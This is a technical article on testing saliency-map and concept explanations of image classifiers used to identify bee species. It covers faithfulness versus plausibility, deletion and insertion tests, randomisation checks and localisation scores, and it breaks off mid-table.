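# Testing explanations of image classifiers against known answers in species identification

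## What would make an explanation of a species identification correct?

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Biologists use classifiers to identify species in photographs of insects, birds and other organisms, often too many for any team of experts to work through by hand. The classifier outputs a name without a reason, so explanation methods try to recover the reason afterwards, either by marking the parts of the picture that mattered or by naming visible traits of the organism. These methods are hard to check because normally nobody knows the true reason. Species identification looks like a promising area for testing them, because experts can state which features separate a species from its lookalikes.

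Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a small bee on a flower as *Andrena bicolor*, a species of mining bee, and two explanations accompany the label. One is a heatmap over the photograph, red on the bee's thorax (the middle section of its body) and fading towards the abdomen and the petals. The other is a list of traits: fuzzy orange (present), smooth shiny dark brown (present), and fuzzy yellow with black stripes (absent). The list follows the format that Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) devised in *CoProNN* for five easily confused German bees, using traits that an entomologist proposed. An entomologist would probably accept both explanations, but whether either is correct depends on whether it is supposed to describe the bee or the computation that produced the label.

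### How a classifier arrives at a species name

A photograph enters a classifier as a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels on a side has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, 150,528 numbers in all, and *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) accordingly treats the classifier as a function from that many numbers to a score between 0 and 1. In a convolutional network, a common design for this work, each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer before it. The result is a stack of feature maps, grids that record how strongly some pattern occurs at each position. Early maps respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger structures such as parts of an object. The last layer condenses everything into one number per species, the class score $S_c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

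$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

With three species and scores of 4, 3 and 1, the probabilities come out at about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent.

Training starts from photographs with known labels and gradually adjusts the network's weights so that the right species gets a higher probability. The labels are the only biological information in this process, and no term in the calculation rewards using hair colour over petal colour. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, also start from the observation that optimising a model for accuracy does not force it to use the concepts that people in the field use.

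Telling species apart is usually fine-grained classification, in which the classes look much alike. *FungiTastic* (Picek, 2025) describes the difficulty as high variation within a class and low variation between classes. Two bees of one species may differ in sex, wear and lighting, while two bees of different species may differ only by a patch of hair. The photographs often come from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers upload pictures of wild organisms and other users help to identify them. For *Towards ML Methods for Biodiversity*, Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2022) collected roughly 30,000 of its bee photographs, covering the 25 species most often encountered in Germany. They used only images marked "research grade", which they describe as agreement between at least two of three observers. Four of the bumblebee species were so hard to tell apart from images that the researchers merged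 them, leaving 22 labels. Their classifier, a 50-layer network already trained on other iNaturalist images, put the right label first for 78 per cent of test photographs and among its top three for 95 per cent. *Deep learning powered real-time identification of insects using citizen science data* (2023) reports a higher figure on different material, over 96 per cent across 2,526 categories of insect.

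A diagnostic trait is a visible feature that experts use to separate a species from its lookalikes. For the three most confusable mining bees, *A. bicolor*, *A. flavipes* and *A. fulva*, *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu et al., 2024) locates the differences on the thorax and abdomen. In the CoProNN scheme, *A. fulva* is orange all over, *A. flavipes* has a smooth, shiny, dark brown abdomen, and *A. bicolor* has the same abdomen and an orange thorax. Chiaburu and colleagues write the answer for *A. bicolor* as the vector [1, 0, 1], where fuzzy orange is present, fuzzy yellow with stripes is absent, and shiny brown is present. These three yes-or-no traits give each of their five species a different vector. Absent traits can matter as much as present ones. In the running example from Mirhaji and colleagues, the expert rule for a green metallic sweat bee requires a green head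 and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, a body that is not fuzzy, and hind legs without dense hair.

### Heatmaps and lists of traits

The heatmap in the opening example is a saliency map, also called an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by its importance to the classifier's output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual colouring, in which red marks features that raise the score of the chosen class and blue marks features that lower it. Methods differ in how they calculate these scores.

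The simplest method is the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) measured how much the class score changes when each pixel changes very slightly. Near any one image, the score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, and the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ is the weight on pixel $i$. Their map shows the size of that derivative and takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. The method fails where the score has levelled off. For example, a score for *A. fulva* might rise with the amount of orange and then stay flat once the bee is orange enough. On a thoroughly orange bee, the gradient for orange would be zero even though orange produced the score.

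Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain the product as a first approximation to how much the output would change if that pixel were set to zero. The method has the same problem with flat regions as the gradient alone, and it gives no credit to a pixel whose value is already zero.

Integrated Gradients deals with the flat regions by adding up gradients along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, and brighten it in a straight line until it becomes the actual image $x$. The score of pixel $i$ for a classifier output $F$ is

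$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. With the exact integral, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the photograph and the baseline. This property is called completeness. But the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline. With a black baseline, the pure black pixels in a bumblebee's stripes therefore receive no importance, even if the classifier relies on them.

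Grad-CAM works on regions instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and average the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight $\alpha^c_k$. They then form the weighted sum and discard negative values:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks used. When the grid is stretched over a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a narrow band of orange hair at the tip of an abdomen can easily fit inside one.

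LIME needs no access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the picture into patches of similar pixels, grey out many random combinations of them, and record the classifier's output each time. They then fit a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The method cannot isolate a property of the whole photograph by greying out patches, so it cannot explain, in their example, a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro.

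SHAP draws on the theory of how to divide a joint cost fairly. It starts from the baseline, switches features on one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. A feature's score is its average contribution over all possible orders of switching the features on. An image 100 pixels on a side has 10,000 pixels and far too many orders to try, so practical versions sample the orders and usually treat patches, rather than single pixels, as the features. They also need a rule for what an absent feature looks like. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider that rule often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

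These choices can change the answer even when nothing about the model is hidden. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues, a bee's score equals the smaller of two quantities, the strength of its orange hair (1) and of its brown shine (3), with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to the orange hair, because orange hair limits the score at every point on the path. The averaging behind SHAP attributes half to each trait. Both calculations are right by their own definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions.

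The list of traits in the opening example is a concept explanation, which names traits that people can understand and scores their relevance. Some concept methods, such as TCAV, measure how sensitive a class score is to a trait that the user defines through example images. Unlike a red patch on the thorax in a heatmap, a list of traits can show whether the thorax's orange color, fuzz or shape mattered, and whether a missing trait counted. It can do this only if someone chose the right traits to include.

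### Right about the bee or right about the classifier

Two standards of correctness, plausibility and faithfulness, apply to all these outputs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language software, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms in ecology. In species identification, plausibility means agreement with what a human expert would say, and faithfulness means agreement with what the classifier used.

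The cues a classifier uses can be entirely different from the traits that distinguish a species. Suppose that nearly every *A. bicolor* in a training collection sits on a blue bellflower, and that the other species hardly ever do. A network could get most of the labels right by learning to detect blue petals. The petals would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data without being a trait of the species. Suppose also that the network uses only the petals.

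A heatmap that highlights the bellflower is faithful but implausible. It is very useful because it shows that the classifier relies on the flower, but an entomologist who expects it to highlight the bee will mark it wrong. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reaction with X-rays. If every training image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, a heatmap centred on the cross looks bad to a user even though it correctly shows what drives the prediction.

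A heatmap on the orange thorax and shiny abdomen is plausible but unfaithful. So is the list of traits, if a separate procedure detected them in the photograph without regard to what the classifier did. Such explanations are easy to build. Mirhaji and colleagues train trait detectors alongside a species classifier and pick the expert rule that best fits the outputs of both. They state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal process, but the danger is that readers will assume it does. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending because the explanation sounds sensible. The harm is milder for an entomologist who trusts the heatmap and takes the classifier to a meadow without bellflowers, where it fails.

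An explanation can also be neither plausible nor faithful, for instance if it highlights a blurred leaf in the corner that neither the expert nor the classifier uses. No method can produce an explanation of this classifier that is both plausible and faithful, because the network learned the wrong features. Ranking methods by their agreement with the entomologist would put the misleading heatmap first and the accurate one near the bottom.

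Real classifiers presumably mix cues, some petal and some thorax, so both properties come in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be graded for a related reason. An explanation simplifies the model, so some inputs will always expose a difference between the two. They also argue that humans cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and that human labels shift the evaluation back towards plausibility. The remaining evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, describes the available tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

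### Does accuracy show that a classifier uses the traits?

Studies that score explanations against expert traits often want to say something about the classifier as well. An argument connects the two, though authors seldom write it out:

1. The diagnostic traits determine the species.
2. The classifier names the species accurately.
3. So the classifier uses the diagnostic traits.
4. So a good explanation of the classifier's output shows those traits.

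A catalogue of evaluation methods published by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, justifies comparing explanations with annotated answers by explicitly assuming that a model that predicts accurately follows the intended rationale. The catalogue also repeats a recommendation to score only images that the model classifies correctly and with confidence, which excludes misidentifications.

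If nothing else in the picture predicts the label, a classifier's high accuracy shows that it uses the trait. Domeniconi and colleagues built a set of images to meet that condition. They pasted circles, squares and triangles onto busy illustrations from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They took the backgrounds for every shape from the same pool, with different backgrounds for training and testing. The backgrounds did not predict the label, so their models must have used the shapes to reach about 99 per cent accuracy.

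A classifier can identify bees accurately from photographs without using the diagnostic traits. Suppose the bellflower appears in 95 of every 100 photographs of *A. bicolor* and in 5 of every 100 photographs of other species. A classifier that checks only for blue petals then answers the question "*A. bicolor* or not?" correctly 95 per cent of the time. A second classifier that examines only the thorax and abdomen might be equally accurate, but only the second uses the diagnostic traits. Testing both on new photographs from the same source would not reveal this difference, because the bellflower would still appear mostly with *A. bicolor*.

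Ribeiro and colleagues found this pattern in a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of held-out examples, but it relied on words such as "Posting", which has no connection with either subject. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

Similar coincidences probably occur in photographs of wild animals, because species live in different places and volunteers photograph what they come across. Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues describe iNaturalist's data as opportunistic and without a structured sampling strategy. *Image background assessment as a novel technique for insect microhabitat identification* (2023) uses the backgrounds of online insect photographs as data on where people encounter honey bees, European wasps and drone flies. A network could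 in principle learn to use the same background information. Bent and colleagues cite a classifier that could tell groups of birds apart by their habitat instead of their form. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that if certain birds appear only in front of trees, an outline of the bird cannot serve as the true explanation, because the model may be using the trees as well.

Accuracy places some limit on what a shortcut can explain. If the best possible guess from the background were right 60 per cent of the time, a classifier that scored 78 per cent would have to be using something more. A researcher would need to measure how well the background alone predicts the species. Even then, the result would show only that the classifier used other information, which might not be the listed traits. It could rely on wing veins, body proportions or a texture that no entomologist has named. The DFKI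 catalogue warns of models that find valid reasons beyond the ones humans supplied. Such a classifier would be using the bee but would still fail the comparison with the listed traits.

A low score is therefore ambiguous. When a heatmap misses the expert's traits, it may misrepresent the classifier, or it may accurately show that the classifier uses other cues. Sundararajan and colleagues encountered this problem with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf. Their method marked pixels on both the leaf and the insect. A test that counts only importance inside a box around the animal would treat the leaf pixels as errors, although the surroundings may have contributed to the prediction. They reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a faulty method from a faulty model.

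### Three sources of ground truth

Ground truth, the answer treated as correct when an explanation is scored, can come from expert knowledge. In 2022, Chiaburu and colleagues outlined the head, thorax and abdomen by hand on 726 bee photographs and measured how much of each heatmap fell inside the outlines. In 2024, Chiaburu and colleagues used trait vectors such as [1, 0, 1] as the ground truth. This kind of ground truth describes the species. It works on ordinary photographs and needs no access to the network, but it measures plausibility, and it describes the classifier only to the extent that the classifier uses the traits.

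A researcher can also plant a cue in the photographs, for example by adding a small mark to every image of one class before training. The mark then predicts the label by construction, but the network could still have learned the label from the bee. Before using the mark as ground truth about the model, the researcher needs to remove it and see whether the prediction changes.

Changing an image and measuring the effect on the classifier's score can also provide ground truth by itself. If covering the thorax lowers the score for *A. bicolor* and covering the flower does not change it, the thorax mattered more to this classifier on this photograph, whatever an expert would have predicted. This measures the model directly, but as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the score may drop simply because the training images included nothing like a bee with a grey square for a thorax. Computer-generated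 animals reduce that problem because their makers can remove a wing or a beak cleanly and include such incomplete animals in the training images.

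## How are explanations judged when no correct answer is known?

Most researchers who propose a saliency method have no list of the traits experts use to compare its maps with, and have not planted a cue in the images. They rely on automatic tests that need only a classifier, some images and the saliency map. These tests check for a property that a correct explanation should have. For example, hiding the pixels that a map ranks highest should lower the classifier's score.

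### Deleting and restoring pixels

A deletion test, also known as pixel flipping, starts with the whole photograph and the probability the classifier gives the species. The tester ranks the pixels by their scores in the saliency map, replaces the top few per cent with a neutral filling, and runs the classifier again, continuing down the ranking until the whole photograph has been replaced. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the classifier relied on, the probability should fall sharply early on. An insertion test starts with the fully replaced image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the probability should likewise rise early.

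Both tests reduce the results to the area under a curve. If $p_k$ is the probability after step $k$ of $K$ equal steps, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

A smaller area under the curve is better for deletion, and a larger one is better for insertion. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the usual practice of filling deleted pixels with zeros and starting insertion from a blurred copy of the image. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) applies both tests to 500 images from fine-grained datasets and replaces 1.8 per cent of the pixels at a time with heavily blurred ones, which takes about 56 steps.

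The main argument for these tests is that they measure the model directly, so nobody needs to outline body parts or know about bees. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that people can annotate where an object is, but not which evidence a model used, because that evidence is internal to the model and may lie outside the object. If a classifier recognises *A. bicolor* by the bellflower, covering the petals lowers its score, and a map that highlights them does well on deletion.

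But the standard curves follow the probability of only one class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) objects that they do not measure whether an explanation distinguishes a class from a similar one. This matters a great deal for species identification. Covering the whole bee will usually lower the probability of *A. bicolor*, so a map that only outlines the bee can score well without locating anything that separates *A. bicolor* from *A. flavipes*.

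### When either of two traits is enough

A worse problem arises when a classifier has two cues and needs only one. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for a function that gives the same output whether one or both of its two inputs are present. Whichever input the tester removes first appears useless, because the other is enough to keep the output the same.

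Suppose a classifier's output for *A. bicolor* starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if the orange thorax, the shiny abdomen or both are visible, and rises by another 0.2 if the wings are visible. An ordinary photograph then gets 0.9. Hiding only the thorax or only the abdomen leaves the output at 0.9, because the other trait is still visible. Hiding only the wings lowers it to 0.7, and hiding the thorax and abdomen together lowers it to 0.3. A tester who hid only one part at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that, of the three, only the wings matter.

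Running the whole curve helps only partly. Here are the areas for three maps that rank the same three parts in different orders:

| Order of importance in the map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| thorax, abdomen, wings | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| wings, thorax, abdomen | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| thorax, wings, abdomen | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The map in the bottom row scores worst of the three by deletion and best by insertion, and both calculations are correct for this classifier. Deletion gives a better score to a map that ranks the two interchangeable traits next to each other, because the output falls steeply only when both are gone. Insertion gives a better score to a map that ranks one of these traits last, because restoring it adds nothing once the other is back.

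Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three established criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the selected features are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only the selected features remain, so lower is better. The third criterion, infidelity, tests how well a map predicts the effect of random changes to the input. In the bee example, an explanation that names only the thorax has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.2. One that names only the wings gets 0.2 and 0.6, which is better on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

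Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever picks a criterion has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. This seems right for species identification too. A developer who wants to know whether the classifier can still identify a bee when its thorax is hidden needs the removal test. Sufficiency is the better criterion for finding which part of the bee is enough to produce the classifier's answer.

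Redundancy is probably common in photographs of animals, because fur and stripes repeat across a body. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) shows an extreme case in aerial images, where one class can fill most of the frame. In one picture of farmland, removing the top-ranked 10 per cent of pixels left the classifier's output at 0.98, and removing half still left it at 0.64. The remaining field looked much like the part removed.

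### Altered images are unlike training images

Sundararajan and colleagues raised a problem that affects every removal test. No bee in the training photographs has a blank square in place of its thorax, so part of any fall in the score may come from the unfamiliar patch rather than from the loss of the thorax.

The patch can also raise the score. Klotz and colleagues blacked out a rectangle of farmland in another aerial image, and the output for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Taken at face value, this would mean the hidden farmland had counted as evidence against that label.

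A simple control is to put the same patch somewhere else. Suppose a black square on the thorax lowers the network's output from 0.9 to 0.5, and a square of the same size on the grass lowers it to 0.6. Most of the drop then has little to do with the thorax. The control is imperfect, since a hard black edge may affect the network differently on a furry body than on a blurred meadow.

Fillings other than black have their own problems. Blur avoids hard edges, but a blurred orange thorax is still orange, so the trait has not been removed. Random noise removes the colour but adds a texture that no bee has. The average colour of the training images is less extreme than black, but a flat beige thorax still looks unnatural. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists further choices that affect the result: the size of the pieces removed, and whether the tester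 follows the predicted class or the true one. It also describes ROAD, a method designed to choose replacements that keep the image close to the training data.

Klotz and colleagues measured how the filling affects the reliability of one removal metric. They scored each version of the metric from 0 to 1, with a high score if its results stay stable under noise too weak to change the prediction and shift under noise that does change it. Filling with uniform random values scored 0.58, black 0.61 and the average colour 0.64. Combining the average colour with removing the least important regions first raised the score to 0.75. These scores describe the metric itself, not the saliency methods it is used to compare.

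### Retraining on the altered images

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a remedy that requires more computation. The tester deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network is trained on images with patches, their unfamiliarity should no longer affect the result. If accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels carried information about the label. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several saliency methods did little better on this test than a random ranking of the pixels.

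But the test uses a different network from the one that needed explaining. Of the two equally accurate classifiers described earlier, one uses only the bellflower and the other only the bee's body. An accurate map of the first highlights the petals. When the tester deletes the petals from every image and trains a new network, that network learns the thorax and abdomen instead. Accuracy stays at 95 per cent, so the correct map fails the test. Zhou and colleagues object more generally that retraining can lead a tester to reject a feature the model used whenever another feature supports the same accuracy.

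Retraining can also favour a wrong map. If a map spreads its highest scores over the petals and the bee, deleting those pixels removes both cues, and the new network's accuracy falls. The map then looks better than the accurate one, although the original classifier never used the bee. Deletion may also fail to remove a cue, because the new network can still recognise a bellflower from the outline of the hole.

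ROAR is therefore better at measuring which pixels hold irreplaceable information about the label than which pixels a particular classifier used. A museum might use it to find out how much information about the species is in the backgrounds of its bee photographs. ROAR requires a full training run for every saliency method and every fraction of pixels removed.

### Scrambling the classifier or nudging the image

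Other tests leave the pixels in place and check whether the map depends on what the classifier has learned. In a parameter-randomisation check, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, the tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. This removes everything the network learned about bees, so if the new map still shows a crisp bee, the map reflects the photograph rather than how the classifier identified the species.

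A related check, RandomLogit, keeps the model's weights but changes the class being explained. It measures how similar the map for the correct class is to the map for a class drawn at random. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, found a similarity of 0.9999 for an old method called Deconvolution and 0.98 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 means identical. Both methods therefore produced practically the same map whatever the class. They still placed their highest-scoring pixel on the object in 78 and 84 per cent of images, respectively, because the edges they trace are mostly on the object.

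These checks can expose a bad method, but passing them proves little. Klotz and colleagues ran five saliency methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images and added a control that filled each map with random numbers. On RandomLogit, scaled so that 1 is best, the random maps scored highest on all three collections, at 0.96 to 0.98, while the best real methods scored 0.73 to 0.83. RandomLogit rewards maps that differ between classes, and two independent sets of random numbers have nothing in common. The weight-randomisation check was better at detecting the control, which scored 0.17 to 0.36, compared with 0.66 to 0.69 for the best methods.

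RandomLogit scores also need careful interpretation when two species look alike. Orange hair on the thorax may count in favour of *A. bicolor* and against *A. flavipes*. A map that shows the size of each contribution but not its sign should then highlight the same pixels for both species, so high similarity between the two maps would be correct.

Stability tests add a little noise to the photograph, too little to change the predicted species, and measure how much the map changes. One version estimates the largest change in the map $\Phi$ relative to the change $\delta$ in the image:

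$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

The assumption that a classifier relies on similar features when it gives similar images the same answer is plausible, but it need not hold for every network. If a classifier switches from relying on the thorax to relying on the abdomen after a tiny change in brightness, a faithful map has to shift too.

A map can also be stable because it contains almost no information. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that Attention Rollout was the most stable method on the one network where they could apply it, but its maps were nearly flat. The highest-scoring pixel in these maps fell inside the box around the object 64 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a random point. In the aerial study, the random maps also scored best on a stability test for two of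 the three collections. That test averages the changes instead of taking the largest, and random numbers look much the same on average before and after the noise.

### How far the metrics agree

If all these tests measured one underlying quality, they would rank saliency methods in roughly the same order. Kavak and Wachinger's November 2026 comparison of fifteen methods on nine metrics can be used to check this. It used three datasets: 1,000 images from ImageNet, a general collection with a thousand classes; 1,480 photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet); and 1,020 photographs of 102 kinds of flower (Flowers-102). The methods explained predictions from two classifiers, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a newer transformer. The test included only images that the classifiers identified correctly.

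Five of the metrics concern faithfulness. Two are deletion and insertion, and the other three correlate the scores in the map with the changes in the output when pixels are replaced. Deleted pixels were given the average colour of the training images. Three more metrics measure how much of the map falls on the object, but the flower photographs have no object masks. The last metric is RandomLogit.

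Kavak and Wachinger's own variant of Integrated Gradients came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. It averages the results from sixteen baselines of random noise instead of using a single black baseline. Its average deletion area was 0.090 and its insertion area 0.458, compared with 0.264 and 0.277 for the black baseline. So a large improvement can show up on almost every metric at once.

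The order of the methods below the winner depends heavily on the metric. Thirteen rows of the results cover both classifiers, with two methods appearing at two settings each. The nine rankings of those rows have an average pairwise Spearman correlation of about 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Excluding the winner lowers the average to about 0.34. Rankings differ even among the faithfulness metrics. Deletion correlates at 0.93 with one of the three correlation-based metrics, the Faithfulness Estimate, and at 0.08 with another, Monotonicity Correlation.

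On both fine-grained datasets, the pets and the flowers, the simple absolute gradient method from 2013 ranked first of thirteen rows on insertion and last on deletion when used with ResNet-50. Kavak and Wachinger used the same filling for both tests, so the filling cannot explain the difference. Redundant cues could explain it, as in the bee example, but the results do not establish that they caused it.

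The raw scores are also not comparable across classifiers. On the flowers, the best insertion area with ResNet-50 (0.221) was lower than the worst with the transformer (0.287). Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of methods also differ considerably between networks. They tested thirteen methods on eight networks, and the rankings by one localisation score had an average correlation of only 0.35 between networks.

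Their study also shows how much a metric depends on its settings. Faithfulness Correlation hides random sets of pixels and measures how well the total importance assigned to each set correlates with the fall in the classifier's output. Nishankar and colleagues found no significant difference between methods on this metric (p = 0.57), and every average was between −0.07 and 0.09. Kavak and Wachinger got 0.207 for their best method and less than 0.08 for every other method. They hid about 5 per cent of the input values at a time and repeated this 100 times per image, while Nishankar and colleagues hid far smaller sets, repeated this 20 times and discarded the signs of the importance scores. Hiding so little probably changes the output too weakly for the correlation to be distinguishable from noise.

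Psychologists face a similar difficulty when they test a trait that they cannot observe directly, and they separate reliability from validity. A reliable test gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied this distinction to saliency metrics. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of the class to be explained and two of other classes, and counted importance as correct if it fell on the right photographs. They then treated each mosaic as a judge who ranks the saliency methods, and measured the agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

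$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the share of positive importance that fell on the right photographs, alpha for ResNet-50 was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on ImageNet as a whole. For VGG11, an older network, it stayed below 0.6. Agreement was higher when the network could tell the classes apart more easily, which suggests that agreement would be lower for related species. Fresz and colleagues also tested a hard case, two similar dog breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, and the saliency methods scored clearly lower on that pair.

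An alpha of 0.88 means that one metric ranks the methods consistently from picture to picture. Different metrics can still rank them differently, and Fresz and colleagues found that theirs usually did. They also note that a map highlighting only one pixel, on the correct photograph, would get a perfect score while giving the user almost no information.

### Which uses survive the criticism

Insertion and deletion are popular metrics, and Møller and colleagues argue that researchers who believe the areas under the insertion and deletion curves measure faithfulness should train a system to produce maps with the best areas. They trained such a system, and its maps scored well on the target and on several other metrics. Their reasoning is sound, but a high score on a test is not independent evidence for a method trained on that test. Kavak and Wachinger raise this objection to DiffIG, another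 recent method, which trains on the same insertion-deletion gap used to score it. On pet photographs, DiffIG's Faithfulness Correlation was practically zero.

Insertion and deletion tests are still useful for showing how one classifier responds to a specified change. If replacing certain pixels with the average colour lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, that is a fact about the model that expert opinion cannot overturn. The evidence that those pixels matter is stronger if the output also falls with other replacements and if the same patch placed elsewhere has little effect. The tester can hide regions in pairs as well as singly, in case two regions provide redundant information. For lookalike species, it makes sense to track the difference between the two class scores instead of one probability.

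The randomisation checks are good for rejecting methods. If a map stays the same when the weights are random, it is unsuitable for finding out what the classifier learned, even if it outlines the bee neatly. Stability can help to choose between methods that have already passed other tests. Both comparisons should include a map of random numbers, because a metric on which such a map can score best does not measure explanation quality on its own.

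## Do saliency maps fall on the right parts of the animal?

Unlike deletion tests, localisation scores require knowledge of animals, because they compare a saliency map with a mask, a marked set of pixels showing where an animal or one of its parts lies. Once somebody has outlined the bee in a photograph, a program can calculate how much of the map's importance falls inside the outline. The score assumes that the classifier relied on the outlined region. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, makes that assumption explicit, and *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) calls the mask a "proxy" of ground truth.

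### Five localisation scores

Let $S_i$ be the importance of pixel $i$, with no negative values, and let $M$ be the set of pixels in the mask. The pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, uses only the pixel with the highest importance:

$$\mathrm{PG}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \arg\max_i S_i\in M\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score is the proportion of hits over many photographs. The original version also counted points within 15 pixels of the mask as hits, because some methods produce very coarse maps.

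The share of attribution inside the mask uses every pixel:

$$\mathrm{Share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}S_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls this relevance mass accuracy, and other researchers call it attribution localisation. Top-k intersection takes the set $P_k$ of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and calculates the fraction that lies in the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the same calculation with $k$ set to the number of pixels in the mask:

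$$\mathrm{TopK}=\frac{|P_k\cap M|}{k},\qquad \mathrm{RRA}=\frac{|P_{|M|}\cap M|}{|M|}$$

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, treats the map as a detector of the animal. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes the procedure, in which the mask gives each pixel its true label and the map gives the prediction. The result equals the probability that a random pixel $i$ inside the mask has a higher importance than a random pixel $j$ outside it, with ties counting half:

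$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(S_i>S_j)+\tfrac12P(S_i=S_j)$$

All five scores run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.3 can be good or bad depending on how much of the picture the animal fills.

### What uninformative maps score

Suppose a photograph is a 5 by 5 grid of cells and the bee fills five of them, or 20 per cent. A uniform map gives every cell the same importance. A centre map gives an importance of 4 to the middle cell, 1 to each of the eight cells around it and 0 to the sixteen cells at the edge. Both maps are the same for every photograph and classifier, so neither explains anything.

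The centre map's scores depend on where the bee is. In one photograph the bee covers the middle cell, three of its neighbours and one edge cell. In another it sits to one side, on two of the middle cell's neighbours and three edge cells. Breaking ties at random gives these average scores:

| Score | Uniform map | Centre map, bee in the middle | Centre map, bee to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
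| Share inside the mask | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Top-k intersection (k = 3) | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
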